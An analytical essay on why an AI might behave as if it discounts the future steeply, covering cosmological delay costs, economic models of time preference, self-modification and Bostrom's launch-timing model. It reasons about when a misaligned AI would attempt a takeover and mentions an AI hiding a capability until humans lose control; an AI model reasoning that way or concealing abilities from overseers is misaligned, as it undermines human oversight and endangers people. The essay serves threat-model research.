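# Why an AI might act as if it discounts the future steeply, and how this differs from impatience

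## What a month's delay costs a patient agent, and what counts as steep

An agent discounts the future when it gives an outcome less weight the later it comes. Economists usually express this as a discount rate, the percentage by which value falls with each year of delay. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible, and did not care when it got them, would have little reason to hurry, since almost everything within its reach today will still be within reach next month. An AI with a high discount rate would take risks to save time. Impatience could cause this haste, but so could a deadline or the prospect of shutdown, even in an agent that doesn't otherwise prefer sooner to later.

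In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed misaligned AI systems (systems with goals that go against their developers' intentions) seizing effectively all power without humans' agreement. He argued that an AI in that position could keep people alive while giving up almost nothing, and then listed exceptions. One is an AI that would lose "much more than 1 part in a million" from a month's delay. He called such an AI effectively "impatient" (the quotation marks are his), and added in passing that several different preferences could probably lead to high discount rates without impatience being a good description of them. He did not say which preferences. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), had earlier named high discount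 rates as one reason an AI might refuse to delay colonising space, also without saying where the rates would come from.

Whether one part in a million is small depends on how much a perfectly patient agent loses by waiting a month.

### The patient baseline

If an agent has no time preference and its utility is proportional to the resources it eventually controls, a month's delay reduces its utility only in proportion to the resources that become unreachable in the meantime. Greenblatt estimated that keeping people physically alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and would use well under one billionth of the resources the AIs could ultimately reach. Christiano also guessed at a slowdown "more like a month than a year", and put the extra resources an AI could get by killing humans at between one billionth and one trillionth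 of the total. He thought the slowdown would be hours or days if the transition were much faster, as some people expect, though he finds that implausible.

Neither of them showed a calculation. The length of the slowdown is a guess about industry and is hard to check, but cosmology determines how many resources are lost for a given delay.

On the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything that could leave Earth, even at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated the rate in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). A light signal that left today could eventually reach any of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within a sphere that now has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. That radius (in units that factor out the expansion) shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume is proportional to the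 cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about three times 1/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord's figure is about one part in 5 billion, or some three galaxies a year. At his rate, a month's delay puts roughly one part in 60 billion of the reachable volume out of reach.

The result does not depend much on the details of space travel. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships near light speed, but Ord finds that the proportion lost to delay is much the same for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses a smaller count of reachable galaxies, about 4 billion, from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. If one of them drops out of reach every two years, a month's delay loses about one part in 100 billion. The difference between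 60 billion and 100 billion doesn't affect anything below.

Greenblatt's and Christiano's figures fit this well. A patient agent that waits a year loses about a fifth of a billionth of what it could otherwise obtain. At that rate, Christiano's range of a billionth down to a trillionth corresponds to delays of five years down to about two days. Over longer spans, Ord puts the loss at 0.02% for a million years and 2% for a hundred million. A patient agent would have to wait about 5,000 years to lose one part in a million, so it would mind that wait about as much as an AI at Greenblatt's threshold minds a month.

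Stars also burn while the agent waits. Ord notes that they will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so the lost starlight would be insignificant to a civilisation that could use a reasonable fraction of the remaining mass-energy. An agent that could use only starlight would have somewhat more reason to hurry. Using resources late, as opposed to reaching them late, may even be an advantage, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. An agent that wanted as much computation as possible might do best to collect its resources early and leave them unused for hundreds of billions of years. Other physicists have questioned that strategy, and Ord treats the gain as an upper bound.

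All this assumes that the standard model of cosmology is right about dark energy, the unknown component that drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. In one alternative that Ord describes, the expansion tears everything apart at a finite date. Even a patient agent would then have a deadline, but a month would still be a minute part of a wait of billions of years. In another, there is no finite limit to how many galaxies an agent could reach, so waiting would not put any of them out of reach. Current measurements favour the standard model but do not exclude either alternative.

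### Delay cost as a gamble

Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss by any ordinary measure, equal to thousands of stars every second. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) nevertheless rejects a strategy of haste, arguing that the relative loss is what matters. In his later paper, he explains why by weighing speed against safety. Going more slowly for a year is worthwhile if it improves a civilisation's chance of reaching its launch date by even one part in 5 billion.

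The same trade gives a definition that works for any agent. Its delay cost is the largest probability of total failure that it would accept to avoid a given delay, here a month, to its whole project. Suppose the agent can start now with a probability p of total failure, or start a month late with no such risk. It is indifferent between the two when

(1 − p) × U(now) + p × U(failure) = U(delayed)

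where U is the agent's utility for each outcome. Solving for p gives the delay cost:

p = [U(now) − U(delayed)] / [U(now) − U(failure)]

The fraction of its value that the agent loses through the delay would be a simpler measure than p, but it depends on the value assigned to failure, and utility in decision theory has no natural zero. Suppose success now is worth 100, success a month late 99, and failure 0. The delay seems to remove 1% of the value. If we add 900 to all three numbers, the agent makes exactly the same choices, but the delay now lowers the value from 1,000 to 999 and seems to remove only 0.1%. The formula for p gives 1 in 100 both times, because the added constant cancels.

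How bad failure is for the agent also changes its behaviour. If success is still worth 100 now and 99 after the delay, but failure is worth 90, its delay cost rises to 1 in 10. An AI might value failure that highly if it expects a tolerable existence under human control after a failed attempt. If it expects something far worse than nothing, say −900, its delay cost drops to 1 in 1,000. The delay loses the agent one unit in each of these cases. For the patient baseline, failure means no resources and a utility of zero, so p is the share of resources lost, about 1 in 60 billion.

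An agent that loses only a tiny fraction of its resources by waiting is not necessarily indifferent to delay. By Ord's count, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, and an agent whose utility is proportional to resources would still refuse to give that up for something it valued less. One commenter made a similar point to Greenblatt, that a billionth of the reachable galaxies may still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars in it. Greenblatt replied that by a small motivation he meant a willingness to spend a small fraction of one's resources on something, however much that fraction could buy. The disagreement is about what the AI gets in return for the delay, whereas the probability p measures how much it loses by delaying, relative to everything it has at stake.

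### How steep is one part in a million?

A monthly delay cost converts easily into an effective discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent's choices imply that value falls with delay, whatever the reason. If failure is worth nothing to the agent and each month costs the same fraction p, the yearly rate is

r = 1 − (1 − p)¹²

which for small p is very nearly 12p. One part in a million a month is therefore about 0.0012% a year. At that pace, value would take some 58,000 years to halve.

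People discount far more steeply than this, at least when researchers ask them about money. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews decades of attempts to measure the rate and finds very little agreement, though most of the results were well above market interest rates. In one study it describes, by Frederick and Daniel Read, respondents named the sum in thirty years that would be as good as $100 today. The median answer was $10,000, which implies that value falls by about 14% a year. When respondents instead named the sum today that would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50, which implies a fall of 2.3% a year.

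| Agent | Cost of one month's delay | Effective yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient baseline | 1 in 60 billion | 0.00000002% |
| AI at Greenblatt's threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0012% |
| Agent discounting at 1% a year | about 1 in 1,200 | 1% |
| People naming a sum today | about 1 in 520 | 2.3% |
| Agent discounting at 3% a year | about 1 in 400 | 3% |
| People naming a sum in thirty years | about 1 in 79 | 14% |

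The two human rows are only a rough guide, because a question about $100 measures a marginal discount rate, which is how much more one extra unit is worth now than later. Someone can have a high marginal rate and still care very little about a month's delay to everything they hope to achieve. This caveat hardly matters for the comparison, though, because even the more patient of the two answers implies a loss per month of delay almost 2,000 times Greenblatt's figure.

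So an AI at the threshold would seem far more patient than a person but far hastier than the patient baseline, which loses some 60,000 to 100,000 times less from the same delay. Which comparison matters depends on what the AI could gain by waiting.

Whether a discount rate counts as steep depends on how much the agent gains by waiting. Suppose another month of preparation would raise the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds from 99.8% to 99.9%, a gain of about one part in a thousand. The AI at Greenblatt's threshold waits, since the gain is a thousand times the loss from delay. An agent that discounts at 1% a year also waits, though only just, and one that discounts at 3% a year goes ahead at once. Now suppose the only reward for waiting is worth a billionth of the AI's resources to it, which is the case Greenblatt had in mind when he discussed weak motives to spare people. The patient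 agent still waits, but the AI at the threshold does not, because its loss from a month's delay is a thousand times the gain.

The yearly figure also assumes that every month of delay matters equally. An agent with a deadline six weeks away might lose almost nothing from a one-month delay and everything from a two-month delay. A yearly rate inferred from its choice about the first month would be very low, and would badly underestimate the loss from the second. For such an agent, the yearly rate is at best a convenient unit, and any loss from delay has to be reported with the length of the delay.

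### Time discounting and time preference

Greenblatt's quotation marks point to a problem economists have long had. Frederick and colleagues deal with it by separating two terms. Time discounting is caring less about a later consequence for any reason, including reasons that make the consequence less valuable or less certain. Time preference, also called pure time preference, is the narrower idea of preferring to have the same utility sooner, and this is what "impatience" properly means.

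The standard economic model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, shows where each of the two enters. A person at time t values a stream of consumption c as

U = Σ D(k) × u(c at time t + k), with D(k) = [1 / (1 + ρ)]ᵏ

Here u is the person's well-being in a given period, and D(k) is the weight the person now gives to well-being k periods away. Pure time preference is the rate ρ. If ρ is zero, every period counts equally. Even then, delay can make an outcome worth less by lowering the well-being the person can expect from it, since the good may spoil or the person may not live to enjoy it. An observer who sees only the choice and fits a single ρ to it will record these effects as time preference. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this form.

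The Scottish economist John Rae had described a clear case of the difference a century earlier, in 1834. Frederick and colleagues quote his observation that sailors, soldiers and people who live in unhealthy climates spend freely, and that the same people become frugal once they settle somewhere healthy. If Rae was right, they became frugal because they were more likely to live to use their savings, not because their characters had changed.

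Modern measurements have the same weakness. Frederick and colleagues list several other factors that get mixed into them, including doubt about whether the later reward will ever arrive, inflation, and the lower value of an extra dollar to someone who expects to be richer by then. Most of these push the measured rate up. They suspect that, with proper controls, many choices would imply much lower rates of time preference, "possibly even zero". They have not measured this, and they concede that it is not obvious where to draw the line between time preference and other reasons for discounting. Still, a high measured rate is weak evidence of impatience even in people, whom economists can question at length.

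They were writing about human beings, so applying their distinction to an AI deciding whether to wait a month before expanding into space is a reconstruction, but it does make sense of Greenblatt's remark. An AI could have a delay cost far above one part in a million, and so a high effective discount rate compared with the patient baseline, even if its pure time preference were exactly zero. Greenblatt didn't name the preferences behind such a rate, so the candidates have to come from economics, decision theory and reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), where most of them arose for other purposes. The simplest candidate is pure time preference.

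## Impatience itself: constant and declining discount rates

Economists usually model pure time preference with a constant discount rate, although people's answers in experiments tend to better fit a rate that declines as the delay grows. The difference matters a great deal for an agent that plans billions of years ahead. Applying either kind of rate to an AI's choice of launch date is again a reconstruction.

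### A constant rate

Under exponential discounting, value falls by the same proportion with every year of delay. A good that is t years away gets the weight

w(t) = e^(−rt)

where r is the yearly discount rate. (Samuelson's D(k) does the same job for separate periods.) At 1% a year, a good counts for 99% of its full value if it is a year away and 37% if it is a century away.

Suppose something puts the agent's whole project back by d years. Everything the project would have yielded now arrives d years later, so every weight shrinks by the same factor, e^(−rd), and the total shrinks with them. If failure is worth nothing to the agent, its delay cost is

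p = 1 − e^(−rd)

For a discount rate of 1% a year and a delay of one month, p is about 0.00083. The formula does not include the project's size or duration, so an exponential discounter would accept the same risk to avoid a month's delay whether it hoped to run one factory for ten years or a galaxy for a billion years.

This regularity distinguishes a constant time preference from other reasons for haste. An agent that prefers 100 units of utility in one year to 100.5 in two must also prefer 100 units in fifty years to 100.5 in fifty-one, because only the gap between the dates matters. The rate must also be the same for every good. Otherwise, Frederick and colleagues point out, we would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference" instead of a single trait. A guarantee that the later good will arrive should make no difference either. An agent that stops hurrying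 once it has such a guarantee was worried about risk. People often fail these tests. In a study by Richard Thaler, respondents' answers implied a rate of 139% a year for $15 but only 29% for $3,000.

A constant rate also makes the distant future almost worthless. At Greenblatt's threshold of 0.0012% a year, a good delayed by a million years keeps only about 1/160,000 of its full value. Most of the galaxies that Ord counts as reachable are billions of light years away. An exponential discounter at the threshold would still care about much of the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light years across, but hardly at all about the rest of the universe. At 1% a year, even the far side of the Milky Way would be worth almost nothing to it. So if an AI wants distant galaxies and still minds a month's delay as much as the threshold rate implies, a constant rate of time preference can't be the explanation.

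### A declining rate

Hyperbolic discounting does allow that combination. In its simplest form, the weight on a good t years away is

w(t) = 1 / (1 + t)

The discount rate at any delay is then also 1/(1 + t), so it starts at 100% a year, drops to about 9% at a delay of ten years, and keeps falling. A good that is a million years away still has a millionth of its full value, far more than an exponential discounter at 1% would give it.

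Much of the evidence for this pattern in people comes from questions about money. Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply average yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. However, Frederick and colleagues compared the rates from many studies and found that the decline disappears once they leave out delays of a year or less. Daniel Read split a two-year interval into three parts and found about the same rate in each, but a lower rate when he asked about the two years as a whole. This suggests that people discount more when a delay is divided into smaller parts, which could look like a declining rate in studies that only compare short delays with long ones.

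Hyperbolic weights can make an agent change its mind merely because time passes. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example with t in days. On Monday, an agent learns that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday. Seen from Monday, the 16 units are worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 units are worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent hopes it will wait. On Tuesday, the 16 units are worth 16 and the 30 units only 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

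To find what a month's delay costs such an agent, suppose that success yields a constant flow of value for T years, and that failure yields nothing. With t in years again, adding up the weights from the start to year T gives ln(1 + T), where ln is the natural logarithm. A delay of d years removes ln(1 + d) from the beginning and adds almost nothing at the end, so

p ≈ ln(1 + d) / ln(1 + T)

For a flow that lasts 10 billion years, the denominator is about 23.03. A month's delay removes 0.08, which is about 0.35% of the total, or 1 part in 290. The table compares this loss with the losses for two exponential discounters.

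| Delay to the whole project | Exponential, at Greenblatt's threshold | Exponential, 1% a year | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0001% | 0.083% | 0.35% |
| 1 year | 0.0012% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 years | 0.12% | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 years | 1.2% | 99.995% | 30% |
| 1 million years | 99.999% | 100% | 60% |

The hyperbolic agent minds the first month of delay about four times as much as the agent that discounts at 1%, but it minds a thousand-year delay much less. It places four fifths of its total weight on times after the first century, so it could be in a great hurry today and still care a lot about distant galaxies.

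The figure of 0.35% depends heavily on the unit of time. If t is in days, the loss from the first month is about 12%, and if t is in centuries, it is only about 0.0045%. The theory does not specify which unit would apply to an AI. The length of the flow matters much less, since cutting it from 10 billion years to 10,000 only raises the loss to 0.87%.

Economists often replace the hyperbola with a simpler function. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), David Laibson describes quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives the present period a weight of 1 and later periods the weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ discounts at a constant rate, while β, a number between 0 and 1, further reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. Laibson uses β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 as an illustration. If each period is a day, these values make $100 now preferable to $110 tomorrow, which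 is worth only about $65 today. If both payments are moved thirty days later, the preference reverses, because the $100 is now worth about $44 and the $110 about $48.

This kind of impatience gives an agent little reason to hurry a long project. If the project would bring no benefits until next year, β reduces its value by the same factor with or without a delay, so it doesn't change the fraction lost by waiting. Even if the benefits would begin immediately, β makes little difference. Take an agent with β = 0.6, no other discounting (δ = 1), periods of a month and a constant flow of benefits lasting 10 billion years. If the flow starts a month late, it lasts just as long, but no month of it gets the full weight of the present. The agent loses 0.4 of a month's value out of 72 billion, or about 1 part in 180 billion. That is less than the patient agent loses in a month to the expansion of the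 universe. An AI could therefore choose small immediate rewards over larger later ones and still have almost no reason to rush a takeover whose benefits would last for billions of years.

### Which agents keep to their plans

The hyperbolic agent in the table would also change its mind about its own project. Suppose a month of extra testing would cut the risk of failure by 0.1 percentage points. If the launch is ten years away, the agent plans to do the testing, because from that distance a month's delay seems to reduce the project's value by only 0.037%. When the launch date arrives, the same delay reduces it by 0.35%, so the agent skips the testing even though it has learned nothing new.

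An agent is time-consistent if it later carries out the plan it now thinks best, as long as nothing unexpected happens. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) found that when discount weights depend only on how far away a good is, only exponential weights make an agent time-consistent. In his example, someone decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. The decision depends on the ratio of the weight for a two-year delay to the weight for a one-year delay. A year later, the same decision depends on the ratio of the weight for a one-year delay to the weight for no delay. If the person is never to revise the plan, these two ratios must be equal, and so must the ratio for every other pair of neighbouring years. Each weight is then the same fraction of the one before it, which is exponential discounting.

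The result holds only because the weights depend on delay alone. Strotz also considered weights that depend on the calendar date. He might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason does not grow stronger as the day approaches. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) generalised his theorem to cover such cases by letting an agent use a different list of weights at each age. They proved that the agent is time-consistent exactly when, at every later age, its weights for the remaining dates are the original weights for those dates multiplied by a constant. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes no choices, so the agent must in effect keep its original weights.

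Any pattern of weights can therefore be consistent if the weights are attached to fixed dates. An agent that cares equally about every reward up to some date and about nothing afterwards will keep to its plans, but one that always looks the same number of steps ahead may not. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that considers only the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward only once: 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At every step it waits for the slightly larger reward at the next one, so it ends up with nothing. Its short-sightedness makes it procrastinate forever, which shows that a strong bias towards the near future does not always lead to haste. Lattimore and Hutter also show that a small inconsistency does little harm. The loss, judged by the agent's original weights, can't exceed a bound that shrinks as the successive lists of weights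 become more alike, so rounding errors in an exponential discounter's weights won't cause a failure like this one.

An agent may also take an earlier reward because it foresees that its preferences will change. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward now that it values at 8, or start on a longer plan that it values at 9. It knows that halfway through the plan its discount weights will have changed, and that it will switch to an option that it now values at only 5. It therefore takes the 8, even though it would prefer to complete the longer plan. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't value the later rewards enough to wait for them.

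An agent can be consistent with any degree of patience. One that never discounts satisfies Strotz's condition, and so does one that discounts by half every hour.

### Does impatience survive self-modification?

An advanced AI might be able to rewrite its own goals or build a successor with different ones. If it saw its impatience as a defect, it might remove it.

An exponential discounter has no reason to make itself more patient. Suppose it discounts at 1% a year, and next year it will choose between 100 units immediately and 100.5 units a year later. Today it values the first option at 99.0 and the second at 98.5. If it made itself perfectly patient now, it would later choose to wait for the 100.5, which it currently considers the worse option.

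Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put this argument in mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent with a constant discount factor can replace its utility function, or its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions), at any step. They prove that if the agent predicts the effects of such changes correctly and judges them by its current utility function, then under every optimal policy it essentially does not modify itself. So the agent would reject a patient policy as a replacement. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues explicitly that an optimal agent of this type would not choose to change its discount rate.

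Frederick and colleagues regard an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit as the most compelling one for time preference. Parfit argued that people may reasonably care less about their distant future because fewer of their present hopes and ideals will survive into it. An AI that keeps its goals intact can't justify impatience in this way. It is also doubtful that the argument describes people, since Frederick found no relation between how steeply his respondents discounted money and how stable they thought their identities were.

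A hyperbolic discounter, by contrast, does have a reason to change itself, because it expects its later self to make choices that it now disapproves of. Strotz described two responses for people in this position: they can commit themselves in advance, as savers do when they lock money away, or they can choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an AI may have a third option that people mostly lack, which is to rewrite its preferences. If m is the time since the rewrite, its weights become

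w(t) = 1 / (1 + t + m)

These are the original weights, now tied to fixed dates, so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The rewrite doesn't make the AI any more patient today, because m is zero and a month's delay still lowers the project's value by 0.35%. The AI becomes more patient gradually. The same delay to the same project would lower its value by 0.037% after ten years, 0.0045% after a century, and one part in a million after about 5,800 years. Without the rewrite, the loss would return to 0.35% every time the AI reconsidered. Such an AI would be in a hurry now but would want its successors to be more patient than it is.

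The AI might not make the change immediately. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that its designers may have blocked such changes, that it may prefer to restrict its later self in other ways, such as by limiting that self's intelligence or information, or that it may hide its ability to make the change until humans no longer control it. It would also need a clock that still works as intended near black holes or at close to the speed of light, where time passes at a different rate. Their suggestion that the AI might put off the change because it would lose resources in even a few nanoseconds is less convincing. For the agent in the table, the loss from a nanosecond's delay is only about one part in 10¹⁸, which is trivial next to the benefit of keeping to its plans.

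One objection to the claim that exponential discounters stay impatient is that an agent that discounts steeply enough hardly cares what happens tomorrow, so it should not mind building a successor that never discounts. The mathematics partly supports this. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, at most a fraction γⁿ of an agent's attainable utility depends on what happens after n steps, where γ is the discount factor per step. If value halves every hour, everything after the first day accounts for at most about 1 part in 17 million. The agent still has a reason to care about its successor's later conduct, but saving a tiny amount of effort today would outweigh it.

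Such an agent would, however, care a lot about what its successor does on the first day, and a patient successor might sacrifice that day for the sake of later ones. Suppose the agent wants as much of some product as possible, and hands its machines to a successor that doesn't discount. The successor might spend the first week building more machines instead of the product, and the agent would lose almost everything it cared about. The agent therefore wants a successor that will do the right things for a day or so. It is nearly indifferent to everything after that, so it has no reason to prefer a patient successor either. If copying its own goals is the easiest way to get the right behaviour on the first day, it will copy its impatience too. If training a new system is easier, the successor's long-term goals could be almost anything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an agent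 should modify itself only when it strictly gains by doing so, which would settle ties in favour of its existing goals, but that rule doesn't help an agent that is designing a new system from scratch.

So the objection counts against the assumption that an extremely short-sighted AI will have short-sighted successors, but it is much weaker at the rates in the table. An agent that discounts at 1% a year places 63% of its total weight on the first century of a constant flow, and would care about its successor's behaviour for most of that time. The hyperbolic agent places 80% of its weight after the first century, so it is even more likely to care what its successor wants.

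## Goals with a deadline, and goals about things that perish

An agent that doesn't prefer sooner to later can still lose a great deal from a month's delay. It may care about nothing after a certain date, have a task to finish by a deadline, or care about things that are disappearing while it waits. This section's account of what such goals imply for an AI is again a reconstruction, except for the case of people now alive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled.

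### A fixed end date

Suppose an agent wants as much of some good as it can get before a date T, its horizon, and gives no weight to anything later. An AI whose goal is to maximise a company's profit this year would have such a horizon, and so might an AI that learned to care only about reward within a training episode, since episodes end.

If the agent's project yields a constant flow of value as soon as it succeeds, then success at time t is worth T − t years of that flow. A delay of d years removes d of them. If failure yields nothing, the delay cost is

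p = d / (T − t)

A month is a millionth of about 83,000 years, so an agent with a shorter horizon than that is above Greenblatt's threshold. An AI that cared equally about every year until the year 10,000, and not at all about later years, would seem very far-sighted by human standards, but it would still lose about ten parts in a million from a month's delay.

| Time left before the horizon | Cost of one month's delay |
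|---|---|
| 5 billion years | 1 in 60 billion |
| 83,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 12,000 |
| 100 years | 1 in 1,200 |
| 10 years | 1 in 120 |
| 1 year | 1 in 12 |
| 1 month | everything |

With a century to go, this agent accepts the same risk to avoid a month's delay as an agent that discounts at 1% a year. The exponential discounter would accept that risk at any date, but the agent with a horizon accepts ten times as much after ninety years and a hundred times as much after ninety-nine. Its preferences have not changed, and because its weights are attached to fixed dates, it could have predicted from the start that it would accept more risk later. By contrast, an agent that always looks exactly a century ahead would accept a 1 in 1,200 risk to avoid a month's delay, however many years had passed.

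The cut-off at a horizon T is itself a time preference, since the agent ignores a good merely because it comes after T. But the agent is indifferent between getting something tomorrow and getting it a day before the horizon, whereas an impatient agent would prefer to get it tomorrow.

Few large projects produce results immediately. If an AI needed L years after a takeover to build anything it wanted, only T − t − L years would be useful to it, and a delay of d would use up d / (T − t − L) of that time. With ten years left and nine years of building to do, a month's delay uses up 1/12 of the useful time, compared with 1/120 if no building were needed. The AI would be in the greatest hurry just before the end of the next year, after which the project couldn't deliver anything before the horizon and further delay would make no difference.

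The flow might also grow. If an AI spread in all directions at a constant speed through evenly scattered resources, the amount it controlled would grow with the cube of the time since it set out. By starting late, it would lose the last and richest part of the flow, so the loss from delay would be about four times as high. The threshold horizon would then be some 330,000 years instead of 83,000. Either figure is too short for an AI that wants other large galaxies, because the nearest one, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away. A horizon could explain haste in an AI that wanted the Earth, the solar system or much of the Milky Way, but not in one that wanted most of the reachable universe.

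### Tasks with a due date

An agent that must finish a task by Friday gets the full value if it finishes on time and nothing if it doesn't, so finishing on Wednesday is no better than finishing on Friday. If the work takes two days and the agent has five, it can delay for up to three days without losing any value. If it delays longer, it misses the deadline and loses all of it.

This sharp jump depends on the agent's knowing exactly how long the work will take. Suppose it doesn't, and let F(s) be the probability that the work takes no longer than s. If the agent has a time S left and starts now, it finishes on time with probability F(S). After a delay of d, the probability is F(S − d). The delay cost is therefore

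p = 1 − F(S − d) / F(S)

An agent might face a deadline on a project that will take between six and twelve months, with every length in that range equally likely. With eighteen months left, a month's delay doesn't affect the chance of success. With twelve months left, it lowers that chance from certainty to five in six, so the agent would accept a risk of up to 17% to avoid the delay. With nine months left, the agent would accept a risk of up to 33%. With seven months left, the project can succeed only if it starts immediately, so the agent would accept almost any risk to avoid the delay.

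An agent can rarely be sure that a project won't overrun. To keep the expected loss from a month's delay below one part in a million, the agent would have to be almost certain that the extra month wouldn't matter. An AI that only wanted to be very sure of finishing on time might therefore start long before it seemed to need to, and an observer could mistake this caution for impatience.

### Goals of finishing soon

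Some tasks have no deadline but are better finished sooner. Designers of reinforcement-learning tasks often create such a goal by giving the agent a small penalty for every step, so that it learns short routes.

Suppose an AI's only aim is to cure a disease as early as possible, and each year of delay is equally bad. If it fails, human researchers will find the cure anyway, but L years later than the AI would have done. By the definition of delay cost, a delay of d years is then worth a risk of

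p = d / L

If failure would set the cure back by a hundred years, the AI would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,200 to save a month. If humans would find the cure only five years later without the AI, it would accept a risk of up to 1 in 60 to save the same month, because it would lose less by failing. Its acceptable risk would fall below one in a million only if it regarded failure as at least as bad as an 83,000-year wait. If failure meant that nobody would ever find the cure, and the AI put no limit on how bad a long wait could be, no finite saving of time would justify any risk. A goal of finishing as fast as possible can therefore make an AI either reckless or extremely cautious, depending on what would happen after a failure.

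The formula resembles the one for a horizon, with L in place of the time left. Whether the AI's haste grows depends on what determines L. If humans will find the cure in 2126 whatever the AI does, the stakes shrink every year and the AI becomes more willing to gamble. But if a failed attempt would always set research back by a century, a month of delay matters equally whenever the AI considers it.

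### People now alive

Even the patient agent's galaxies are perishable in a sense, but an agent that cares about something shorter-lived loses a larger share of what it values each month. An agent that cared only about the adult mayflies alive today would lose everything it values within days.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be best for the people now alive. The launch might kill everyone. If it went well, it might cure ageing, and about 170,000 people die each day before it happens. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery, but will probably die before long without it.

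His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them an average of about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that people could expect to live 1,400 more years after a successful launch. If they could expect only 60 more years, the highest acceptable risk would be a third.

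Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Before the launch, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ = 1/40, and after a successful launch at m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r. The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

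or immediately, if this is negative. At that date, the benefit of a little more safety exactly balances the additional deaths. If the initial risk is 50% and declines by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. If the risk declines by 90% a year, it gives less than two, because the work is soon done. If it declines by only 1% a year, the best course is to launch immediately, because waiting achieves so little. Bostrom finds long delays worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes progress at a moderate to slow pace.

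This haste also differs from impatience in Bostrom's model, where adding pure time preference usually makes people wait longer. Most of what they gain from a launch lies centuries ahead, so discounting shrinks it, whereas a failed launch would kill them now. With an initial risk of 20% that declines by 10% a year, his equations give a wait of about eight months without discounting and about two years and eight months with a 3% discount rate. The effect reverses only if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon.

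Other changes to the model make less difference. Better living conditions after the launch favour an earlier date, up to a point. If people value their thousandth extra year less than their first, they should take less risk. Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. In that version, it is often best to pause then for a few months or years, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

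In the model, a month's delay means a loss of about 0.2%. This figure is too high for a short delay because the model assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses less than a fortieth of its members in the first year. About 170,000 people die each day in a world of a little over eight billion, or about 0.75% a year. At that rate, a month's delay means a loss of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600.

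The lower figure affects Bostrom's results as well as the loss from delay. Replacing 1/40 with 0.75% lengthens the eight-month wait in the example above to about eleven years. This is an overestimate, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, but waiting several years would still be worthwhile.

The loss also varies greatly between people. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low risk of death that Bostrom hopes everyone will have after the launch, so they would lose almost no expected years of life from a month's delay. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would lose about 0.8% of their expected years. The two could disagree about the launch date even if they were equally impatient.

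The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that its person-affecting premise, the view that only the interests of existing people count, nearly determines its conclusion. If the deaths of future generations don't matter, and only superintelligence can give present people much longer lives, then almost any gamble with humanity's survival will look worthwhile. Many existing people also want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and counting only their own life-years leaves these wishes out.

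Bostrom suggests that people's wish to protect their grandchildren by waiting may roughly cancel their wish to save their parents by hurrying. That doesn't answer the objection about humanity's survival. But he leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and notes that his own earlier research found that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count and the delays reduce the risk of extinction. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The objection is a strong reason not to treat his launch dates as advice to governments, but it doesn't show that an agent with such a goal would behave differently from his model.

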